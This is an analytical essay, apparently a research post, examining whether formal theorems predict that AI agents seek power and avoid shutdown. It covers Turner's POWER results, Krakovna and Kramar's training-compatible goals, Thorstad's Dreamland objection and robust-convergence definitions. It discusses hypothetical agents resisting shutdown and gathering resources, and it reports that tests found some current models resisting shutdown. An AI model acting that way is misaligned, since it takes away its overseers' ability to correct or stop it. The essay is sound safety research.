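An agent that is happy with most outcomes wants protection from the bad one, while an agent that is unhappy with most wants a better chance of the good one. Shuffling the utilities among outcomes never turns one kind of agent into the other, so we can't infer from the symmetry assumption which kind to expect. No measure of power can rank all such positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

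Tarsney argues that absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem because no other position is better for any goal. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, so most agents would be tempted by it unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it.

A small example shows how much these exceptions matter. Suppose an agent has an equal chance of three outcomes worth 1, *m* and 0. It can instead try to gain absolute power, getting the best outcome if it succeeds and the worst if it fails. Trying is worth it if the chance of success is greater than (1 + *m*)/3, which is about 37% if *m* is 0.1 and 63% if *m* is 0.9. We could predict that an agent with an 80% chance would try without knowing *m*, but we would need to know *m* if the chance were 50%.

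Tarsney therefore thinks the prediction's usefulness depends on the circumstances AI systems face. It may be useful if some of them become capable enough to have a real chance of near-absolute power, but of little use if they face many rivals, none of which can hope for such power, and if seeking power is risky and rules out things they want. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry. This is a good answer to Gallow's distinction between "more likely" and "likely", but Tarsney still needs a reason to put the chance anywhere near 50%.

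### Goals that fit the training

The main attempt to supply a more realistic distribution over goals is *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, by Krakovna and Kramar (2023). They start with what an agent did in training and ask which goals would explain it.

Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. One of their examples is CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. They assume that training gives an agent one goal from the set, and that every goal in the set is equally likely.

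The agent then faces a new situation, in which one action shuts it down and the others lead to states that it never visited in training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that it can't get back to any state it did visit. They argue that rewards in the new states don't affect how well a goal fits the training, so we can shuffle them and stay within the set. (This seems to require that the agent also couldn't have reached the new states during training by acting differently. Otherwise, a large reward there could make its behaviour in training a mistake.)

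The proof compares shutdown with a recurrent state, which is one that the agent can keep returning to. Let *x* be the reward for shutdown and *y* the reward for the recurrent state, neither of them negative. Let *V* be the number of times the agent can visit the recurrent state, with later visits discounted. Shutting down earns *x* once, while going to the recurrent state earns at least *Vy*. If *V* is greater than 1, the argument runs as follows:

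1. Suppose that shutting down is optimal. Then *x* ≥ *Vy*, so *x* is greater than *y* (unless both are zero).
2. Swap the two rewards. Shutting down now earns *y*, and going to the recurrent state earns at least *Vx*.
3. Since *Vx* > *x* > *y*, shutting down is no longer optimal.

For example, if the agent reaches the recurrent state on its third step and then stays there, *V* is γ²/(1 − γ). When γ = 0.5, this is 0.5, so the argument fails, but when γ = 0.9, it is 8.1.

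If *n* recurrent states have a *V* greater than 1, there are *n* such swaps, and they never produce the same goal twice. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem implies that at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals in the set favour avoiding shutdown. If *n* is nine, that is at least 90%. Because Krakovna and Kramar assume all the goals are equally likely, the trained agent has at least this chance of avoiding shutdown. As γ approaches 1, more recurrent states have a *V* greater than 1, so the bound rises.

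The model also makes shutdown less attractive than it is in Turner and colleagues' version, because a terminal state gives its reward only once instead of at every step forever. In the example with γ = 0.9, shutdown is optimal only for goals that assign it at least 8.1 times the reward of the recurrent state.

Unlike the earlier theorems, this one yields a probability for a particular trained agent. But that probability comes from assuming that goals are equally likely, which Krakovna and Kramar list as a simplifying assumption they would like others to relax and investigate. It isn't clear what "equally likely" means if the set contains infinitely many goals.

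### A snake and a mouse

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, illustrates what the assumption implies with a case in which you find somebody's pet albino snake unattended. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. You have never been in this situation, but you have learned that stealing is wrong, so you will almost certainly walk away. For Krakovna and Kramar's agent, a goal that favoured stealing the snake would be just as likely as one that favoured walking away, and each further option would make walking away less likely.

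Thorstad argues that AI systems instead learn to recognize features that many situations share, such as theft, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honour some shutdown requests may honour new ones, especially if they are urgent and come with good reasons. Tests have found that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that clearer instructions can reduce this. Thorstad accepts that training may include too few shutdown requests, but points out that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem doesn't address this.

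CoinRun supports part of Thorstad's argument, although it is a case of training gone wrong. When the coin was moved, the agent went to the end of the level, which had coincided with reward throughout training, rather than to a random place. The agent did carry over something it had learned, but it was the wrong thing. This counts against equal likelihood, but it isn't reassuring about shutdown. An agent might learn to stop when asked or to finish its task, and which one it had learned would affect its behaviour the first time the two conflicted.

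Turner made a similar criticism in an exchange with Krakovna, using a network trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in a 5 × 5 block at the top right. In new mazes, the mouse tended to head for the top right and to seek cheese more strongly once it was there. Turner had predicted this, reasoning that networks pick up motivations related to whatever correlated with reward. Treating all goals as equally likely would not predict this. In a maze of 225 squares, for example, a randomly chosen goal square would fall in that block only one time in nine.

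Krakovna replied that the theorem isn't meant to predict everything an agent does. We might be able to say that an agent will probably avoid shutdown without being able to say where it will go. Turner agreed that this follows from the assumptions, but thought the assumptions were unlikely to be true of real networks.

Turner seems to have the stronger argument here. The theorem's prediction about shutdown depends on giving every compatible goal equal weight, and equal weights are bad at predicting where the mouse goes. They could still give the right prediction about shutdown, but that would need separate evidence. Turner also expressed regret about the thousands of hours spent on the power-seeking papers, and objected to treating reward functions as goals at all. Turner still thought power-seeking was reasonably likely, for other reasons.

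### Where other targets could come from

Watching a system converge robustly gives us evidence about its target, and the more we know about the target, the less we need to count possible targets. If the corridor robot returns to "off" from wherever we put it, it doesn't matter that most other targets would have kept it in the room.

But we usually see only part of what a system does. Suppose Flint's robot carries the ball to the bottom of the valley however often we move the ball, but nobody has tried to switch the robot off. Its target might include every state with the ball at the bottom, or only those in which the robot is also still running. Both fit what we have seen, just as two goals fit the CoinRun agent's training. We can't work out from robust convergence how likely each target is.

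To make a prediction, we need two numbers for each target *T* that the system might have. One is *w*(*T*), the probability that this is the system's target. The other is *a*(*T*), the probability that a system with that target avoids shutdown. The probability that our system avoids shutdown is then

the sum of *w*(*T*) × *a*(*T*) over all the possible targets.

Counting amounts to making every *w*(*T*) equal. There are at least three places to look for better values.

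**Designers' choices.** If people set the target, *w*(*T*) should reflect how often they choose each one. A manufacturer of delivery robots, for example, could look up the destinations that customers enter. The count would be a good guide only if customers chose all shuffled versions of a target about equally often, including useless ones. If most useful tasks take a long time and nobody thinks to add an instruction about stopping, customers would be more likely to choose targets that favour staying on. Designers' choices could make shutdown avoidance more or less likely than the count suggests.

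For trained systems, *w*(*T*) is the share of training runs that produce a system with target *T*. Researchers could estimate it by training many systems that differ only in their random starting points, putting each in a new situation where it can shut down, and then adding more places it can go instead. If Krakovna and Kramar's assumption is roughly right, fewer systems should shut down as the number of places grows. If Thorstad is right, the number of places should make little difference, and it should matter much more whether the situation resembles ones in which the systems learned to stop.

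Small physical changes could also give a system a new target, but they don't make all targets equally likely. Suppose a robot stores its destination as a ten-digit binary number, which allows 1,024 destinations. An error in one digit can send it to only ten others. The chance that such an error leads the robot to avoid shutdown depends on how likely each error is, whether the robot still converges afterwards, and whether its new destination gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. The other 1,013 destinations are relevant only if several errors happen at once. If we know that no error has occurred, we know the robot's destination, so the ten alternatives are irrelevant too.

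In all three cases, we also need *a*(*T*). If a landscape had a thousand valleys and we knew exactly how likely a ball was to start in each, we would have *w*(*T*) for a thousand targets. But *a*(*T*) would be zero for all of them, because a ball can't stop somebody from picking it up.

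## Whether robust convergence can replace optimality

To predict whether a system will seek power on the way to its target, we need to know something about its route as well as the target. The power-seeking theorems assume that the agent takes an optimal route, whereas robust convergence only requires the system to reach its target. In some environments, though, reaching the target is enough to imply the theorems' conclusion.

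### From a policy to a closed system

Fixing a policy turns an MDP into a closed system of the kind Flint studies, like the corridor robot and its building. The system's attractors are the states it keeps returning to in the long run. In the eight-state world, the attractor is R1 alone if the agent settles there, or the cycle of L1 and L2 if the agent alternates between them.

Theorem 6.13 of Turner and colleagues is therefore about attractors. If two groups of attractors meet its conditions, for most goals the larger group is at least as likely as the smaller to include an attractor with the highest average reward. The theorem compares a collection of closed systems, one for each policy, while Flint's definition applies to one system at a time.

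This kind of optimality includes some robustness. Turner and colleagues count a policy as average-optimal only if it does as well as possible from every state, including states the agent would never visit if nobody interfered. Suppose R1 has the highest reward. If somebody moves the agent from R1 to R2, it goes back. If somebody moves it to the left room, it can't return because no path leads out, so it does the best it can there. The basin of R1 therefore contains at most four of the eight states. Flint's robot can also fail because one bit of its memory flips, but the model can't represent damage to the agent, because the state of an MDP doesn't include the agent's policy.

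We can also go from convergence to optimality. Suppose a policy brings the system into a target set T from every state in a basin B and then keeps it there. Give each state in T a reward of 1 and every other state 0. No policy can average more than 1 per step, and this one averages exactly 1 in the long run from anywhere in B, so it is average-optimal from there. (With a discount rate below 1, the time it took to arrive would matter too.)

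Robust convergence therefore implies optimality for a rather crude goal, which treats everything in the target set as equally good. This may seem trivial, because, as *Defining optimization* points out, one could argue that a system was optimizing for whatever outcome it reached, just as some utility function fits any series of choices. Dovetail doesn't consider this a serious problem, but thinks a good definition should resolve it. Requiring a large basin helps, because it isn't enough to name the outcome afterwards; the system must also reach it from many other starting points.

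### A tree has no options to count

To translate in the other direction, we have to divide a closed system into an agent and an environment. This is easy for Flint's robot and vase, because we can treat the robot's controller as the agent, its motor commands as the actions, and everything else as the environment. We can't divide a tree this way. POWER averages the best an agent can do across many goals, so it is undefined for a system that has no set of possible actions.

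We could force the tree into the model by giving it only one action in each state, to carry on as it is. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, its POWER is then 1/2 everywhere, because every state it visits has an expected reward of 1/2 and it can't choose between them. A seed, a full-grown tree and a dead stump would all have the same POWER as a terminal state. Alternatively, we could count the opening and closing of its leaf pores as actions, which would probably give a living tree more POWER than a dead one. But counting the growth of its roots instead could give a different number, and Flint's definition gives no reason to prefer either choice.

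Turner and colleagues' version of POWER that counts only the policies an agent knows about can also give 1/2. In their example, an agent that knows nothing about its environment acts at random whatever its goal, so its POWER is the average of a single draw, or 1/2 for uniform rewards. Once it knows how to reach three of the five end states, its POWER is the average of the best of three draws, or 3/4. Once it knows how to reach all five, its POWER is 5/6.

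An optimizing system may be far more competent than the random agent, but like that agent, it does the same thing whichever reward function we use to score it. To give it a more interesting POWER, we would need to know what it would have done with other goals. In the discussion of Flint's essay, someone suggested that a robot that accepts a destination can be thought of as a function from goals to machines. Such a function describes a family of systems, and watching one member doesn't tell us what the others would do.

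### Ten outcomes and a gate

An invented example shows what convergence can do if we supply the family ourselves. Suppose there are ten permanent outcomes. A system can reach two directly and the other eight only through a gate that gives it control of the local electricity supply. Each system in the family has its own target set, which it converges to with certainty and never leaves. We draw the target sets at random, with all sets of a given size equally likely. The systems have no rewards and don't compare plans.

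If each target is a single outcome, 80% of the systems must pass through the gate. A maximizer that gave the ten outcomes different utilities, with every ranking equally likely, would pass through it just as often. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem gives the same figure, because each of the two direct outcomes can be paired with four gated ones of its own. This makes the family 4-fold retargetable, so at least 80% of the targets favour the gate. None of this requires optimality, because it is enough that every system reaches its target.

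A system with a larger target must pass through the gate only if every outcome in the target is behind the gate. The share of k-outcome targets that meet this condition is C(8, k)/C(10, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This share falls as k grows.

| Outcomes per target | Possible targets | Targets entirely behind the gate | Share forced through |
|---|---|---|---|
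| 1 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 2 | 45 | 28 | 62% |
| 3 | 120 | 56 | 47% |
| 5 | 252 | 56 | 22% |

The remaining systems can reach their targets either way, and the definition doesn't determine which way they go. With three outcomes per target, if each system heads for one of its three at random, 80% of all systems still use the gate on average. If every system goes directly when it can, only 47% use it. The family is then no longer retargetable from the direct outcomes to the gated ones, because 64 targets lead to a direct outcome and the other 56 are too few to pair each of them with a different target.

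Optimality wouldn't settle the matter either, because the coarse targets weaken the conclusion here, not the lack of a maximizer. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for each of three outcomes and 0 for the rest is indifferent among those three. Turner and colleagues count a group of outcomes as optimal for a goal if at least one optimal policy ends up there, so a target with outcomes on both sides of the gate counts for both sides and produces a tie. By this count, the gate wins 56 to 0 with 64 ties, even though fewer than half of the agents have to use it.

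Flint's definition supplies neither the gate nor the family of targets, and the result depends on both. If each direct outcome came in 16 variants, there would be 32 direct outcomes and 8 gated ones, and only 20% of single-outcome targets would require the gate. Thorstad uses the same effect deliberately by replacing "off" with a network of harmless states called Dreamland. If counting states is a good guide, most agents should go to Dreamland, and adding such states is an easy fix for the danger. But if a sophisticated agent would see that the states are much alike and value them similarly, counting them was never a good guide. The second possibility seems right for a system with a coarse target, because "somewhere in Dreamland" is one target however many states it contains.

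Assuming that every system converges also ignores how often engineers fail to build one that does. Suppose engineers try to build 100 systems with randomly drawn single-outcome targets, and nine in ten of their attempts to build a system that can get through the gate fail. On average, they aim 80 systems at gated outcomes and 8 of those work, while all 20 of the others work. Only 8 of the 28 converging systems, or 29%, use the gate, so someone who knows only that a system converges should not start from an 80% probability that it uses the gate. The share rises towards 80% as the engineers improve, which fits Turner and Tadepalli's expectation that better training will bring stronger tendencies to seek power.

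### When both routes work

In the gate example, a system whose target lies behind the gate must go through it. More often, resources help but aren't essential. Suppose a robot can go straight to its target and succeed 95% of the time, or first gather spare batteries and tools and succeed 99% of the time. A robot that maximizes its chance of success will gather them, but one that merely tends to reach its target may do either, because 95% is already a strong tendency.

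The batteries would help both robots, so this is the gap Thorstad describes between what would help with a goal and what an agent will pursue. Optimality closes the gap completely. The maximizer would gather resources even to raise its chance of success from 95% to 95.001%, unless its goal gave it a reason not to. For example, if success is worth 1 and gathering resources subtracts 0.05, it takes the modest route, because the extra 4% chance of success adds only 0.04.

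Optimality can also rule out power-seeking. If gathering resources lowered the chance of success to 94%, the maximizer would never do it, while the other robot might gather them anyway because of how it was built. Without assuming optimality we can predict less, but it doesn't follow that systems seek power less.

Robot planning similarly distinguishes reaching a goal from reaching it optimally. In the textbook section *Discrete State Spaces*, a feedback plan gives an action for every state, and it counts as a solution if it leads to the goal from every state connected to the goal, whatever its cost. *2.3 Discrete Optimal Planning* looks for the lowest-cost plan and assigns an infinite cost to any plan that misses the goal. It calls this a trick for making the requirement to reach the goal part of an optimization problem. If there are no other costs, every plan that reaches the goal is optimal,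 so optimality adds a further requirement only when plans that reach the goal can differ in cost.

A stricter standard of convergence can partly replace optimality. If we require a system to succeed at least 98% of the time, only the robot that gathers resources qualifies. Both robots qualify at 90%, and neither does at 99.5%. Flint's definition requires only a tendency to converge, so we would have to choose the threshold ourselves.

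Selection can have a similar effect. Suppose designers start with equal numbers of robots taking each route. After every task, they scrap the robots that failed and replace them with copies of the ones that succeeded. After 50 tasks, about 89% of the robots gather resources, although no robot has compared the two routes. This would worry anyone who relied on robots not being maximizers, but the pressure to gather resources comes from the designers' selection and isn't part of what makes a robot converge.

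*Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* argues that safety research should put much more effort into AI designs that don't maximize an objective function. One of its reasons is that, even if people wrote down the right function, it might be too complicated for them to verify that the AI followed it. The two routes give this proposal some support, since a robot that doesn't maximize can at least take the modest route, though designers would still have to make sure that it did.

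### Whether robustness itself requires resources

One reader of Flint's essay argued that as AI systems become more general, they will become robust to more kinds of disturbance, possibly including people's attempts to turn them off. One might infer, perhaps too quickly, that because robustness takes resources, a system that can withstand more disturbances must gather more resources.

Robust convergence can sometimes replace optimality. Suppose a robot needs 5 units of charge to get a ball to the bottom of a valley. If every state in its basin leaves it with at least 5 units, it can converge without recharging. But suppose the basin also includes states in which somebody has drained its battery to 2 units, which is enough to reach a charger but not to move the ball to the bottom. To converge from those states, the robot has to recharge, whether or not it is optimal.

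More generally, if every path from some state in the basin to the target goes through a set of states G, then a system that starts in that state goes through G. This follows from convergence alone and doesn't require us to count goals. A wider basin can include more starting points of this kind, so the argument holds when

- a disturbance takes away something the system needs to reach its target,
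- the system doesn't have enough in reserve, and
- the only way to recover is to get more.

It fails when recovery is free or the system already has what it needs. Raising the ridges of the valley makes the ball robust to harder kicks, and gravity still does all the work. Engineers could give the robot a larger battery, which would make it more robust without making it gather anything. They could also add a second robot that takes over if somebody switches off the first. The pair would then be robust to the loss of either robot, though neither would resist being switched off. (Anyone who wanted the ball left where it was would still have a problem.)

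Even when robustness requires resources, it often requires a limited amount. Suppose the robot has a 5% chance of failure and each spare battery halves it. A robot that has to be 99% reliable needs three spares, which bring the chance down to about 0.6%. A maximizer always does slightly better with one more, so if extra batteries have no downside, it never has a reason to stop collecting them. A robot with a fixed standard would need an unlimited supply only if the disturbances were also unlimited, as when an opponent keeps finding new ways to drain its batteries, and no real system is robust to unlimited disturbances.

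Flint's definition also makes it awkward to say that a system gains resources. The system already includes the spare batteries, so a robot that picks one up only rearranges the system's parts. To say that the robot has gained something, perhaps leaving others with less, we have to separate it from its surroundings, which brings back the division that a tree doesn't have.

### Goals with no finishing point

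Some goals have no end point, even if nothing disturbs the system. One reader of Flint's essay gave the example of trying to travel as fast as possible. No set of states can be the target, because the system tries to go faster whatever speed it reaches. The reader proposed replacing the target set with a utility function and calling a system optimizing if it keeps increasing that function despite perturbations. Dovetail similarly replaces the target set with an ordering.

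Flint worried that this would make every system an optimizing system, because we can always find some ranking of states that a system climbs. The reader offered the counterexample of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. The rock stays wherever it is put, so only a constant utility function seems to fit. Flint agreed, and suggested that a constant function should count as no optimization. Another reader thought target sets had much the same problem, since we can always define the target to include wherever the system ends up. Both versions need some limit on the target sets or utility functions we may choose, such as requiring that the target set be small or that the utility function have peaks that the system reaches from far away.

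Increasing a utility function is a much weaker condition than maximizing it. Suppose a vehicle travels at 50 km/h, then 75, then 87.5, each hour closing half the remaining gap to 100. It keeps speeding up but never reaches 100. If it stopped for an hour to fit a bigger engine, it could then travel at 200. A vehicle maximizing its long-run average speed would stop, but one that has to go faster every hour can't. Gathering resources often involves a similar temporary loss, so a rule of constant improvement can exclude the behaviour that the theorems predict.

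The utility function does bring back part of optimality, because it ranks outcomes within the target set. In the gate example, let each system rank the ten outcomes, with every order equally likely. A system that accepts any of its top five outcomes has to use the gate 22% of the time. The figure rises to 47% if it accepts only its top three, and to 80% if it accepts only the best, which makes it optimal. Shrinking the target towards the top of a ranking therefore turns robust convergence into optimality and makes the system more likely to have to use the gate.

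A goal with no upper limit may have no optimum to converge towards. Suppose an agent can wait as many days as it likes and then receive a permanent daily income of one dollar for each day it waited. Waiting one more day always raises its long-run average income, but if it waits forever it gets nothing. No policy is optimal, so a theorem about optimal policies can't apply. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by using finite MDPs, in which some state always has the highest reward. The goal of going ever faster fits their model only if there is a top speed.

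People may also give a system an open-ended instruction without giving it an open-ended utility function. Thorstad discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials. When Thorstad gave the same aim to GPT-4o, an older language model, it listed sensible strategies and rejected giving people tumours because of the harm. A model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of what a much more capable system would do if it could act. But something besides speed evidently shaped the answer, so we can't assume that a system told to work as fast as possible will treat every gain in speed as worthwhile.

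## Whether the environment has the required symmetries

The gate example gave simple numbers because we could pair each direct outcome with four gated ones. The power-seeking theorems need the environment to provide the same kind of pairings. One critic argued at length with Turner in online forums that many environments don't provide them. Thorstad worries instead that designers can reverse the result by changing how many states represent nearly the same thing.

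### Why a close match isn't enough

A relabelling changes which states an option visits, but not how much time the agent spends in each. Suppose going left leads to a fair coin toss between two permanent endings. Going right offers a choice of two doors, each leading to a fair toss between two further endings. Every option gives two endings a probability of 0.5 each, so we can relabel the option on the left as either of those on the right, and Theorem 6.13 applies. Now suppose the coins on the right land heads 60% of the time. Relabelling can't turn probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 into 0.6 and 0.4, so the theorem no longer applies.

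The tendency to go right remains, though. Of the six reward functions that each reward a single ending, four favour going right, whether the coins there are fair or bent. Turner and colleagues describe their conditions as sufficient, so the conclusion may also hold where the conditions fail. They hope for later results about sets that are "almost similar".

There is some reason to expect such results, because at any fixed discount rate below 1, a small change in the probabilities changes the value of each option only slightly. If going right is strictly better under some goal, it remains better when the change is small enough. An arbitrarily small change can alter the ranking only for goals under which the options were equally good. This doesn't amount to a general theorem, because how small the change must be depends on the goal.

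### A ghost that moves at random

The critic claimed that the theorems generally don't apply to random environments, and gave the example of Pac-Man with one ghost that moves at random. The game-over state shows where everything was when the player died, including that ghost. A player who survives the present moment therefore can't guarantee reaching any particular game-over state, so the options still open to that player include no copy of an option that guarantees one.

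The objection is right about the wording of the results. To compare a surviving player with a dead one, Proposition 6.12 requires the survivor to have an option that leads with certainty to a single state and stays there. Corollary 6.14 requires two such states. This version of the game has none, so the paper's conclusion about Pac-Man holds only if the ghosts are predictable, which the critic thought was mostly true of the real game. But the theorem can still apply to some random environments. It covers the fair coins because both sides offer the same kind of gamble, though few real environments are likely to match so closely.

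### Loops and reversible steps

The critic also listed loops in the state graph and reversible actions as cases where the theorems may fail. Loops cause a problem when one side has a kind of loop that the other lacks. Their presence alone doesn't, since the eight-state world has loops on both sides.

For example, suppose one route leads to three rooms that a robot must cycle through forever, and another leads to a choice of 100 separate rooms, where it stays in whichever it picks. If all the rewards differ, the second route is better in at least 100 of every 103 orderings of the rewards, because it is better whenever one of the 100 rooms has the highest reward. Theorem 6.13 can't show this, because the first route splits the robot's time equally among three rooms and nothing on the second route does that. The theorem would apply if doors between the 100 rooms let the robot cycle through three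 of them as well, even though cycling through three rooms is never better than staying in the best of them.

The theorems can apply even when the agent can take a reversible action, so the critic's claim that they never do is too strong. Suppose a robot at a junction can step into either of two lobbies. The first has two one-way exits and a door back to the junction, while the second has only one one-way exit. Each exit leads to a different permanent ending. Stepping into the first lobby is reversible, but Proposition 6.9 still implies that it leads to at least as much POWER as stepping into the second for most distributions, because only the step into the second has to be irreversible. The results about where an agent ends up have no reversibility condition.

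A better example from the critic is a car on a one-way street with five stops. The car can stay where it is or drive on, and the last stop represents shutdown. If the car is far-sighted and every ordering of the stops' values is equally likely, it leaves the first stop four times out of five, because the best stop is probably farther along. Driving on lowers its POWER from 5/6 to 4/5 if rewards are uniform and independent, so the car tends to give up POWER. Turner replied that the choice isn't a proper fork, since a car that waits can still drive on later, and agreed that the paper should have explained this condition better. The corollary about shutdown still holds, because the car stops before the end in four orderings out of five.

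Turner and the critic also disagreed about the robot that crosses a room containing a vase. The critic pointed out that we can swap "broken" and "intact" in every state, which turns each goal that favours an intact vase into one that favours a broken vase. Turner answered that the claim was only that most robots won't break the vase immediately, since a robot that leaves it intact can break it later. Turner eventually suggested that both points were correct, and this seems right. The two kinds of goal balance in the long run, while Proposition 6.9 concerns the immediate choice. However, the obvious swap matches the proposition's wording only if the robot can't return to its starting place. If it can, the swap would have to exchange the state where the robot is back at that place and the vase is broken with the starting state, where every option begins.

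### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the symmetries to get the opposite result. In his version of the eight-state world, "off" is replaced by Dreamland, a network of harmless states that each stand for some internal process, such as counting sheep. The agent can move from any of these states to any other in one step, but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so for most reward functions, and at every discount rate, entering it is at least as likely to be optimal as entering a room. Three states would be enough, provided the agent can also stay in any of them.

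In the Pac-Man example with two survival endings and one shutdown state, survival is best for 2/3 of the orderings. If we split shutdown into five states with separate values and leave the survival endings unchanged, survival is best for only 2/7, or about 29%. With 100 shutdown states, it is best for about 2%.

Defenders of the theorems can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case the danger is easy to fix, or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would value the sleeping states similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second reply, but thinks it gives up the style of argument the theorems depend on, because we can then conclude little from the fact that "off" is usually a single state.

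Accepting the first option may be less damaging than Thorstad suggests. An agent that goes straight to Dreamland does no work, so people who want a useful machine would train it not to go there. We would again need to know what it had learned from that training. The second option is a more serious problem because it raises the question of what we should count in the theorems.

### Counting only the differences that matter to a goal

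The best reply is to count two states separately only if the agent's goals can distinguish them. Turner had already argued much of this in *MDPs are not subjective*, which discusses why we can't model one game-over state as an enormous number of states that look the same to us. Turner's answer is that engineers fix the states when they decide how to encode what the agent observes. If the agent sees the game screen, and there is only one game-over screen, then there is one game-over state. Turner accepts that if rewards could distinguish that many game-over states, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

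On this view, five sleeping states count as five if the agent's goals distinguish between them, and otherwise as one. This makes the count non-arbitrary, which answers part of Thorstad's dilemma. But we have to know something about the agent's goals before we can count, and the theorems seemed attractive partly because they required so little of this knowledge.

The same post also appeared as *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, where a commenter objected that Turner had only moved the subjective choice to the design of the agent's interface. For example, someone could describe Pac-Man with three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and survival. Avoiding the ghost then gives the player no more options than dying. Turner replied that the interface is a fact about the agent people build, so we can make a separate prediction for each design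 we think likely. Turner also thought it plausible, but did not claim, that the choice of encoding would make little practical difference. Dreamland shows that it can make a large difference if the goals depend on the distinctions the encoding makes.

Turner later extended the theory to rewards that depend on features of a state instead of assigning every state its own number, as real designers do when they give points for touchdowns. In one example, the agent can end up in two places on the left or three on the right, but its reward depends only on the shape marked where it stands. The left offers a triangle and the right offers a circle or a star, so going right is best, or tied for best, under at least two-thirds of the ways to shuffle the weights on the three shapes. Counting places instead of shapes would guarantee this for only half.

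If all five sleeping states share the single feature "off", and the cherry and apple each have a feature of their own, survival is again better for 2/3 of the orderings. But features can also weaken the tendency. If the only features are "alive" and "dead", survival is better for only half of the orderings of their weights, however many things a living agent could do.

Some features have no symmetry. Suppose the features are the agent's two map coordinates, and the agent can end up at (−1, −1) on the left or (1, 1) on the right. With weights of 1 and 2, going right earns 3 and going left earns −3. Going right still earns more if the weights are swapped. With weights of −1 and −2, going left earns more in either order. The theorem therefore can't guarantee anything about this world. A symmetry carries over from states to features only if shuffling the states and then reading off their features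 gives the same result as reading off the features and then shuffling those.

Sometimes knowing the features makes the count unnecessary. Turner considered an agent trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II, with a reward equal to a weighted sum of its final resources. If every weight is negative, the agent should learn to discard its resources and then be indifferent to losing. If any weight is positive, successful training should teach it to gather that resource, which requires staying in the game. Turner reasoned this out without training such an agent. If the reasoning is right, the prediction comes from knowing that designers reward resources, and would hold even if they never used most of the shuffled goals.

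The critic raised a related problem about records of an agent's actions. If an agent describes its every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the state includes the blog, then different sequences of actions never lead to the same state. For example, suppose a player presses one of two buttons three times, and the first press decides whether it lives. If it lives, the other two presses lead to four different endings. If it dies, they have no effect, so survival is best for four-fifths of the orderings of the five endings. But if a log keeps recording the player's button presses after death, each side has four endings, and survival is best for only half of the orderings.

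Turner agreed that the tendency disappears for most goals over these enlarged states, but replied that such a log would have to record an agent's choices even after somebody had blown the agent up, which a security camera couldn't do. The goals people are likely to give an agent are also much more structured than arbitrary rankings of logs, so Turner still expected power-seeking in practice. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on a claim about which goals are likely, and that claim doesn't follow from the symmetry.

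### Basins as large as one likes

Robust-convergence definitions have a similar weakness. One reader of Flint's essay pointed out that we can add any number of dummy variables to the description of a system and have them reset to zero after each step. Each new variable enlarges the basin but not the target set, where the dummies are always zero. The ball's basin was about 1,000 times as large as its target, which is about 10 bits of optimization. A dummy variable with 1,024 possible values raises this to about 20 bits, although the ball rolls as before. In a less artificial example from the same reader, a program repeatedly sets a variable to zero. The program scores 8 bits if the variable has 8 binary digits and 64 bits if the variable has 64.

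The trick can turn a system that fails the definition into one that passes. The capped bottle of water failed because its basin was no larger than its target set. If the cap contains a counter that always returns to zero, the basin includes every number the counter can show, while the target includes only zero. The bottle and counter together are then an optimizing system. That description may fit the counter, but the water behaves as it did before.

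*Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* raises a further difficulty about infinite spaces. A square-root program may start from any positive number and converge to a small interval around the answer. If we count points, the interval is as large as the basin of starting points, because both contain the same infinite number. We could compare lengths instead, but then somebody has to choose the scale. The reader who proposed the dummy variables suggested using the simplest description of the system, but thought the result would still depend on the observer's prior assumptions.

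The dummy-variable trick doesn't affect the average-reward theorems, because variables that always reset don't add new places to end up. Dreamland does affect them, because its distinctions last. Flint asks us to describe the physical system, which excludes purely imaginary variables but doesn't settle how finely to describe the real ones. Neither framework has a rule for dividing the world into states.

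We also can't tell from a basin whether the theorems' symmetry is present. Suppose the corridor robot always goes to the window and stays there. Two of the three places it could end up are in the room if the building has one "off" state, and two of seven if it has five. The robot never switches itself off, so its basin and target are the same in both buildings. Watching it return to the window, however often, wouldn't show how many "off" states there are, because that number depends on options the robot never takes.

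### When an agent still shuts down after a small change

If we already know how an agent behaves, we can study how well that behaviour survives a change in its environment without looking for symmetry between its options. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one environment will also accept it in a slightly different one. This matters because people test AI systems in one setting and use them in another. The paper models shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave. These states are a target set in Flint's terms, but the disturbance here changes how the system moves between states, not just its current state.

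One of their results uses a bisimulation metric to measure how different two environments are. Two states are close if each action brings similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close. Splitting a state into two that behave alike doesn't change the distance between environments. A Dreamland whose states all have the same reward as "off" is therefore at distance zero from a single "off" state, while a Dreamland with varied rewards is not. For a known reward function, the metric precisely measures only the differences that matter to a goal.

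Suppose every policy within ε of optimal reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average, wherever it starts. Gunter and colleagues prove that in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches a safe state in at most N + 1 steps, as long as no unsafe state closely resembles a safe one.

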